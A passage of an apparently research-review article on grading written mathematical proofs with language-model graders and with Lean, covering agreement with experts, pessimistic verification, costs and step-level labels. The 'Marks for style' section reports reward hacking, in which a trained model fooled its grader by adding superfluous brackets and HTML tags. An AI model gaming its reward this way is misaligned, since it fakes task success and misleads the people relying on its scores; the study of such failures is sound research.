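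Some of ProofGrader's lead may come from its marking schemes and repeated readings. Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the test with two other models as graders, averaging 32 readings of each proof, and added a similar set of 60 problems. The 7-point scale was not consistently better at finding a correct proof. It did better only when results were measured by average points, so they conclude that it is better at finding the best incorrect proof.

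Averaging also gives a binary grader finer scores, since a proof that passes 20 of 32 readings ranks above one that passes 5. But the average measures how often the grader notices a fault, not how serious the fault is.

Partial credit therefore seems most useful when no attempt is fully correct. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used partial credit as a training reward for a 4-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in prose. They applied GRPO to groups of 16 proofs, which the small model GPT-OSS-20B scored from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme. The trained model earned 40% of the marks on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. With up to 2 million tokens per problem to revise its work, it earned 57%, close to Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro.

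These scores also reflect an earlier training stage, in which the model imitated DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. Qu and colleagues removed problems that the starting model failed on every attempt, so their training made little use of partial credit on the hardest problems.

### How well graders agree with experts

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues published the broadest recent test, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, in October 2026. They took the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and inserted mistakes that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts and 20 models graded the resulting 48 proofs.

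The main measure of agreement is 1 if two markers always give the same score and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. A difference of several points lowers it much more than a difference of one. Agreement between the experts was 0.76. No model's agreement with the experts reached 0.70, even when the model was given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these, the best result was 0.53.

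With the aids, all but two of the models marked too generously on average, GPT-5 by about one point and the older GPT-4o by about three. Without them, the Claude and DeepSeek models marked too harshly. Ma and colleagues found the reverse, with graders most generous when they had no scheme. The difference may arise because Ospanov and colleagues' flawed proofs are altered copies of the reference solution, so they closely match the solution the grader is given.

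Ospanov and colleagues improved some graders by having the model argue for each of the eight possible scores and then rate how fair each argument was. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.46 with a majority vote of 16 ordinary readings to 0.63 with this method, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only six problems and 48 proofs. Newer models may do better.

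Good average agreement can hide a serious weakness on hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write 48 proofs for two difficult USAMO problems, and all 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, so it graded about 85% of the proofs correctly even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five readings fixed this.

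### Rejecting a proof if any reading finds a fault

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that strong and weak graders accept correct proofs at similar rates and differ mainly in how many wrong proofs they catch. Taking a majority vote over several readings of a proof doesn't help much to catch wrong ones, because most of the readings may miss the same subtle error.

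Suppose a language model reads a wrong proof 11 times, and each reading has a 30% chance of finding the error, independently of the others. A majority of the readings will find it only about 8% of the time, but at least one will find it 98% of the time. Pessimistic verification therefore rejects a proof as soon as any reading reports a fault. However, a single false alarm is then enough to reject a correct proof. If each reading of a correct proof had a 5% chance of raising one, 11 readings would reject 43% of correct proofs.

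The best grading procedure in Huang and colleagues' tests checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds a fault. They tested it with GPT-5-mini on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad proofs graded by experts. Compared with a single reading, it cut the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 34% to 18%, but raised the share of correct proofs rejected from 8% to 15%.

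Even so, when the proof writer is weak, most of the proofs the grader accepts can be wrong. The table applies those error rates to writers of different strengths.

| Share of written proofs that are right | Accepted proofs that are wrong, one reading | Accepted proofs that are wrong, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 80% |
| 30% | 46% | 34% |
| 60% | 20% | 13% |
| 90% | 4% | 2% |

Real error rates change with the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the prose, so this is only a rough guide.

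Stricter checks also helped Gemini 3 Pro improve its own proofs of the 2025 IMO problems. It scored 13 out of 42 with no checking, 17 when it revised each proof until 12 readings of the whole proof found no fault, and 22 when it used the method that checks smaller and smaller parts. That method also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 full readings.

### Slips and fatal errors

Marking schemes treat slips and fatal errors differently, but the penalty for a slip varies. DeepSeek's scale deducts half the marks, while Ma and colleagues' scheme for the polynomial problem deducts one point of seven. The passing score also varies between studies. On IMO-GradingBench, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) counts 6 points as a pass but Huang and colleagues require all 7, so a proof with one slip can pass in one study and fail in the other.

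ProofGrader's average error of 0.93 points is about as large as the deduction for a small gap. A single score therefore can't reliably distinguish a perfect proof from one with a small gap, though it can usually distinguish either from a hopeless attempt. ProofGrader came within one point of the experts on 78% of proofs, while two experts marking the same proof came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

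Ma and colleagues also examined 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's readings often differed from the experts' score by two points or more. Some readings treated fatal errors, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler case, as small gaps in the justification. Others were too harsh, penalizing an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, counting one flaw twice, or requiring a justification for every trivial step.

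Human markers make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that experts had given full marks but a pessimistic grader had rejected, and sorted them by the fault the grader had named:

| Grader | Proofs reviewed | Serious error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

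When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5-mini rejected proofs that experts had accepted, they were right at least half the time, because the experts had missed a serious error. GPT-5 was right in nearly half of such cases. Nine of GPT-5's rejections concerned minor errors, where the verdict depends on how strict the grading is. Most rejections by the much smaller Qwen model were wrong. Published rates of false rejection therefore make strong graders look worse than they are.

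The mistakes that Ospanov and colleagues planted could test the distinction more directly, since each has a known type. But only 8 of their 77 labels are for computational slips (27 are for logical gaps), which is too few to show how well a grader handles slips.

### Marks for style

A proof's appearance can affect its grade. ProofGrader sometimes gave too many points to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false.

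Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that uses only superficial features to grade proofs, and tested it on 292 proofs with human labels. The rule rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it accepts the proof if it contains a row of three dashes and rejects it if not. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs often separated sections with dashes.

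A grader trained on such data can learn the same shortcuts. After Mahdavi and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning, 54% of the proofs it accepted from a separate set were correct, up from 23%. On problems with known numerical answers, where they had balanced right and wrong solutions from each model, the figure rose only from 60% to 63%. They suspect that the grader had mainly learned to recognize poor style, such as missing justifications, and had not become much better at checking mathematics.

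The proof writer can then learn to exploit these preferences. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this happening with school word problems, where a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters supplied the reward. The grader's scores rose sharply during training, while the trained model's real accuracy peaked early. The trained model had learned to fool the grader by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. Penalizing drift from the starting model limited the damage, as did penalizing large gradients.

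Those problems have known answers, so the researchers could see that accuracy had stopped improving. Most proofs have no known answer to compare against, so trainers would have to ask experts to grade samples throughout training. A stronger grader is harder to fool, and DeepSeek also retrained its grader as the proof writer improved, but neither measure ensures that the grader can't be fooled.

False acceptances matter most on theorems the model cannot yet prove. Lean would reject all eight proofs in a group of wrong proofs, but a grader that accepts 34% of wrong proofs, as GPT-5-mini did in a single reading, would pass at least one about 96% of the time, assuming its verdicts are independent. GRPO then reinforces the proofs that passed. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many groups, but if the grader is consistently more likely to pass proofs in a certain style, training will favour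 that style.

### Graders compared with Lean

A language model can grade a proof for less than a cent. Grayzel compared prices in May 2026 on 200 proofs, each with a reference solution. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.0016 per proof and agreed with the human verdict 87.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.16 per proof and agreed 85.5% of the time. The difference in agreement is too small to rank the two models. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time.

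Grading the 8,192 proofs in a training step like DeepSeek-Prover-V2's would cost about $13 with the cheap grader and $1,300 with the expensive one. However, Claude's ranking of the proofs was closer to the experts', so the cheap grader is better suited to pass-or-fail verdicts than to partial credit.

Grayzel also combined three cheap graders on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. When all three had to agree on a pass, they accepted about 7% of the wrong proofs and rejected 22% of the right ones. About one in seven of the proofs they passed unanimously was wrong. With a majority vote, they accepted 16% of the wrong proofs and rejected 9% of the right ones.

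The table lists these results alongside the Lean results from earlier sections. The error rates come from different sets of proofs, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | Lean, proof written in Lean | Lean, proof translated from prose | Grader reading prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per proof | About 10 seconds of one processor's time | The same, plus one or more translations by a language model | $0.0016 to $0.16 per reading |
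| Partial credit | None in the usual reward | None in the usual reward | Three to eight levels |
| Wrong proofs accepted | Almost none, if the statement is right and the software sound | Few in LeanSide, but the translator can repair mistakes | 7% to 34% |
| Right proofs rejected | Common when the model knows the mathematics but not the library | 27% in LeanSide | 8% to 22% |
| Subjects | Those that Mathlib covers, or for which someone writes the definitions | The same | Any in principle, but most tests use competition problems |

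The grader's ability to judge a wider range of proofs than a theorem prover is still mostly untested. Huang and colleagues tried university-level problems, but GPT-5 labeled those proofs, so the test measured agreement with another grader. Grayzel doesn't claim that the results carry over to proofs without a reference solution, which is the usual situation in research.

A grader's passing grades are least reliable early in training, when the proof writer is weak, while Lean's rejections of translated proofs become least reliable later, when the writer is strong.

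## Using Lean to check or label single steps of written proofs

Lean can also check a written proof one step at a time. The results can score the proof directly or serve as labels for training a grader that reads only prose. In both cases, a failed check often comes from the Lean code rather than the mathematics. In the most detailed audit so far, a judge found no error in 20 of 47 written proofs that counted as wrong because their Lean versions had failed.

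### Translating each step after the fact

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to choose between several written solutions to the same problem. GPT-4o turns each step of a solution into a Lean statement that is true if the step is justified. If the step rearranges an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the hypothesis and the new one the conclusion. A prover then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement. Each step ends in one of four states: it needed no check, GPT-4o couldn't formalize it, the prover proved it, or the prover failed.

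GPT-4o produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of 43,652 steps (71%) in solutions to 500 competition problems, and the prover proved 81% of those statements. However, whether the prover proved a step was only weakly related to whether the solution was right. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps it failed to prove. Some proved steps will inevitably come from wrong solutions, because a wrong solution can contain many sound steps.

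Liu, Yuan and colleagues concluded that errors in translation and proving make it impossible to give each step a precise reward. They instead use a small neural network to score the whole solution from the sequence of states, and multiply its score by that of an ordinary learned scorer. Using the combined score to choose among five solutions by Llama 3.1 gave a correct one for 60.0% of the problems in a standard test set, compared with 58.1% for the best learned scorer alone. The checks need about four to eight times as many model calls as a learned scorer, which makes them computationally demanding for reinforcement learning.

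A disproof is much stronger evidence against a step than a failed proof. In *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a prover therefore attempts to prove both the translated step and its negation while a model is still working on a problem. The system then reports to the model whether Lean confirmed the step, refuted it or did neither. The model can try a different approach after a refutation, but has to check the step itself if neither proof succeeds.

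### Training on formal solutions

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, a method that needs no translation because language models write their solutions to logic puzzles and simple word problems directly in a formal language. The solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle then label each step as correct or incorrect.

Suppose the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". A model might derive C from B and "A implies B", when the step needs "B implies C". Z3 searches for a case in which B and "A implies B" are true but C is false. It finds one, so the step gets the label "incorrect".

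Kamoi and colleagues trained graders on 40,000 formal steps, half of them wrong, and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of model-written prose solutions in which people have marked the first error. A grader based on Llama 3.1 ranked a correct step above a wrong one 77.3% of the time, up from 67.4% before training. When the grader had to choose among seven solutions to each problem on four mathematics benchmarks, the share of correct choices rose only from 53.0% to 54.7%.

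Training on exact labels can also make a grader too strict. In one problem, x had to be a whole number, and the solution correctly narrowed it down to 4.2 < x < 5.44, after rounding 5.444… to 5.44. The rounding doesn't change the answer, which is 5, but the grader's score for this step fell from 1.00 before training to 0.68 after.

### Writing each step in prose and in Lean

In *Safe*, the translator has to work out the formal meaning of prose that another model has already written. *FoVer* trains its grader without prose proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step in prose and Lean at the same time.

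The work started with about 17,800 Lean theorem statements, mostly from collections of competition problems. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one proof attempt for most of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest. Each numbered step in an attempt pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code that carries it out.

The model is given the theorem but never Lean's output. If it had the error messages, it would fix its mistakes or give up, and a grader needs those mistakes as training data. The model isn't told to make errors either, so its mistakes come from trying to prove the theorem.

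Lean then checks the proof. Since each sentence has its own Lean code, an error points to a particular step. A second model call reads the theorem, the steps and Lean's output, and chooses one of four verdicts:

- **Correct.** The proof passed and the prose matches it. Every step gets the label "correct".
- **Reasoning error.** The proof failed because of a mistake or gap in the mathematics. The steps before the first failure get the label "correct", and that step and all later ones get "incorrect".
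- **Repair.** Only the code is at fault, for example because of a missing bracket or a theorem that Mathlib has renamed. The model may patch the code once without changing the mathematics, and the proof stays in the data only if it then passes.
- **Discard.** The theorem makes no sense as stated, or the prose and the Lean code describe different mathematics.

In one attempt with a real error, the task was to prove that, for every k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. The model chose n = 1, which is not greater than every N. The first three steps, including this choice, were labeled "correct" because Lean reported no error until step 4, the attempt to prove that 1 > N. Step 5 correctly states that 1 divides the sum, but it was labeled "incorrect" because it came after the failure. The labels therefore mark where the Lean proof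 first failed, which can be later than the mistake that caused the failure.

The labels also don't show how serious an error is. In the proofs of a² + b² ≥ 2ab, Attempt A, with its sign error, and Attempt B, with its hopeless assumption, would both be labelled "incorrect" from the first bad step onwards. Attempt C, whose only fault is the name of a library theorem, could pass after a repair.

### How often a failure in Lean is a mathematical error

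Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues audited the labels with Claude Opus 5, without showing it the labels. It first read 100 proofs and named the earliest incorrect step in each, if there was one. It gave a usable answer for 99. It found an error in one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and in 27 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A pass in Lean was therefore a much more reliable sign that the written proof was correct than a failure was that it was wrong.

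A second audit checked which failures were misleading. The model that assigns the verdicts also sorts reasoning errors into ten classes. Six are mathematical, such as a faulty identity or a missing case, and four concern the formalization, such as applying a library theorem in a form that doesn't fit. The judge read 30 failing steps from each of six of the ten classes and decided whether the mathematics in each step was true and adequately justified.

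| Class of the first error | Steps judged sound | Share of all incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal: rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 (93%) | 2.7% |
| Formal: misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 (87%) | 9.2% |
| Formal: other | 26 of 30 (87%) | 9.5% |
| Formal: automatic tactic that cannot do the job | 23 of 30 (77%) | 13.4% |
| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 (43%) | 21.3% |
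| Mathematical: invalid bound in an inequality | 13 of 30 (43%) | 11.3% |

A typical formal failure occurs in a proof that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n. The step uses the true fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean code names the library theorem in a form that Mathlib doesn't accept. The repair rules seem to allow correcting the name, but the second model classified the error as a misapplied theorem.

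Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed every proof whose first error was in a formal class. These made up over a third of the incorrect proofs. This left 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 labelled steps in total.

Many wrong labels probably remain. The two mathematical classes in the table account for about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If the judge is right about 43% of them, roughly 900 proofs have a sound step where the label puts the first error. With only 30 steps per class, the true share could plausibly be from 27% to 61%. The audit didn't cover the other four mathematical classes.

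The judge is a language model from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs. If it missed real errors, the labels are more accurate than the audit suggests. Human experts have checked a similar question only on a smaller scale, in Guo and colleagues' study of students' proofs. Their system rejected few correct steps, but about 30% of the faithfully translated steps it rejected were correct.

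In one example from *LeanPRM*, the label looks wrong. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a fourth power. Each of the nine primes below 26 appears an odd or even number of times in a number's factorization, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square.

Step 5 claims that n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them match, so one can remove that pair and repeat. The Lean code for this step failed, and the step is labeled an unjustified assumption, although the written argument is sound.

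The gap is in step 6, which assumes that each pair gives a different square root. Two pairs can give the same root, since 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². The Lean version of step 5 doesn't match the written step, because it already counts roots and the written step counts pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted step 5 and first objected to step 6, and the benchmark marks their answers as wrong.

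### Training a grader on the labels

The grader is a small model, Qwen3-4B. It reads the theorem and the prose steps without any of the Lean proof, then labels each step and gives an overall verdict. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using the reward

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V, \qquad R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i.$$

V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. R_c is the share of correct steps that the grader labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If a proof has no errors, R_step is 1 when the grader accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

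Suppose a proof has six steps and the last two are wrong. A grader that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, so R_step is 0.5. It still gives the right verdict on the whole proof, so its reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The table compares this with other answers.

| Steps flagged | R_step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 6 only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 0.30 |
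| None | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying R_c by R_i means that the grader earns nothing for its step labels if it gives all six steps the same label.

The grader could also have guessed whether a proof was correct from the type of problem, because one collection supplied 93% of the incorrect proofs and another supplied 75% of the correct ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeated the rarer kind of proof within each collection until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common. They also removed incorrect proofs in which words such as "invalid" revealed the error. Some hints survived this filter, as in the example with n = 1, where the failing step is described as the weak point of the construction.

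### Results against human labels

For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 solution steps that people had labelled. The table gives the scores as percentages. Claude Fable 5.1, a much larger commercial model, had no special training for the task.

| Benchmark and task | Untrained | PRM800K labels | LeanPRM labels | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
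| LeanPRM-Bench: label every step of a proof correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify: accept or reject a solution | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| ProcessBench: find the first error, if any | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| PRMBench: find the first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench: accept or reject a proof | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

The grader with LeanPRM labels did better on four of the five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench matters less than the other benchmarks because it comes from the same process as the training data and shares its conventions. One of these conventions is that if a proof stops before reaching its conclusion, the last step counts as incorrect even if it is true.

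On ProcessBench, the LeanPRM grader scored 8.1 points below the PRM800K grader and barely above the untrained model. ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The benchmark also counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while LeanPRM's labels penalize any unjustified step.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference explains most of the gap, but they haven't tested it directly. In a longer training run, the number of steps the grader flagged before the first marked error rose from 158 to 379. That fits their explanation, but mislabeled sound steps in the training data could have the same effect.

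The benefit was also small when the grader had to choose a proof. The LeanPRM grader picked a correct proof from 16 proofs of an olympiad problem 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K grader and 32.4% for a random choice. The PRM800K grader was too lenient to help much here, accepting about 79% of all proofs when only 30% were correct.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from Lean. LeanPRM contains full proofs, while PRM800K contains solutions to problems with short final answers, so the grader may have benefited mainly from seeing proofs. To find out, someone would have to train the same grader on the same proofs with labels from a language model. Practice in solving problems doesn't explain the improvement, since another copy of the model trained to solve problems scored only 48.3% on LeanPRM-Bench.

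### Small proof tasks from a textbook

A prover may fail to prove a step even when the step is correct and its translation is faithful. In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They split 3,015 exercises with solutions from B. P. Demidovich's Russian problem book in mathematical analysis into 26,116 small proof tasks, or gaps.

A language model first rewrites each solution in a structured language that stays close to prose but that a program can read. A mostly automatic stage then makes every variable and assumption explicit. Finally, a program turns each claim in the solution into a separate task, with the earlier claims as assumptions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers similarly turned the subgoals of a Lean outline into separate theorems.

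GPT-5.6 Sol translated the tasks into Lean, and several language models compared each translation with the source. If any model flagged a possible problem, a person decided whether the translation was faithful. Every task has a reference proof that Lean accepts, so all are provable.

Goedel-Prover-V2, the best of three specialised provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters, solved 35.4% of the gaps in eight attempts but only 4.3% of the whole theorems. Xie and colleagues also tested general models on 280 gaps and the 280 exercises they came from. These are the percentages solved within eight attempts:

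| Model | Gaps | Whole theorems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 39.6 | 5.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 35.7 | 4.3 |

The gaps are easier partly because the textbook supplies the plan and all the earlier results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 solved the same share of gaps, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved 50% more theorems, so writing a whole proof evidently takes skills that filling gaps doesn't.

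Scoring each gap can show progress that a score for the whole theorem misses. The specialised provers solved at least one gap in 72% to 78% of the theorems they failed to prove, and at least half the gaps in 19% to 23%. Trainers could give partial credit for solved gaps, but this would favour the textbook's approach. On theorems that these provers did prove, they solved only 75% to 79% of the gaps on average, so they could sometimes prove a theorem but not every step of the textbook's solution.

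In a system that checks written proofs, each unsolved gap would be a false rejection. The two best models failed on 12% of the gaps. If failures were independent, a correct solution with seven gaps, the median number, would pass every check about 40% of the time. These models had eight attempts of limited length. Models that can read Lean's messages and revise their proofs would probably do better.

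Rejection rates would also depend on the subject. The specialised provers solved 39% to 44% of gaps about functions, limits and continuity, but only 18% to 20% of those about integrals that depend on a parameter.

### What step checks still depend on

The solutions in *ProofGap* come from a textbook, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a checker can find a wrong step. Wrong steps are also harder to translate faithfully. In Guo and colleagues' study, experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 wrong ones (19%). The unfaithful translations of wrong steps often corrected the student's mistake.

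The problem with 1,985 numbers shows that writing the prose and the Lean code together, as in *LeanPRM*, doesn't guarantee that they match either. When a check fails, something still has to decide whether the mathematics is at fault. *LeanTutor* (2026), a system for checking students' proofs, treats many kinds of Lean error as a mistake by the student, although the paper acknowledges that the translation may be wrong instead. *LeanPRM* uses a language model to make this decision, which determines which failures become training labels.

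Lean's messages are of limited help with this decision. Guo and colleagues had a model rewrite them in plain language without seeing the student's proof. The rewritten messages identified the mistake as a human collaborator would for only 61 of 97 rejected steps. Most of the others were about details much finer than the student's step.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their grader as a reward for training models to write proofs, but they haven't tried it. A grader that picks a correct proof only slightly more often than chance would give a weak signal.
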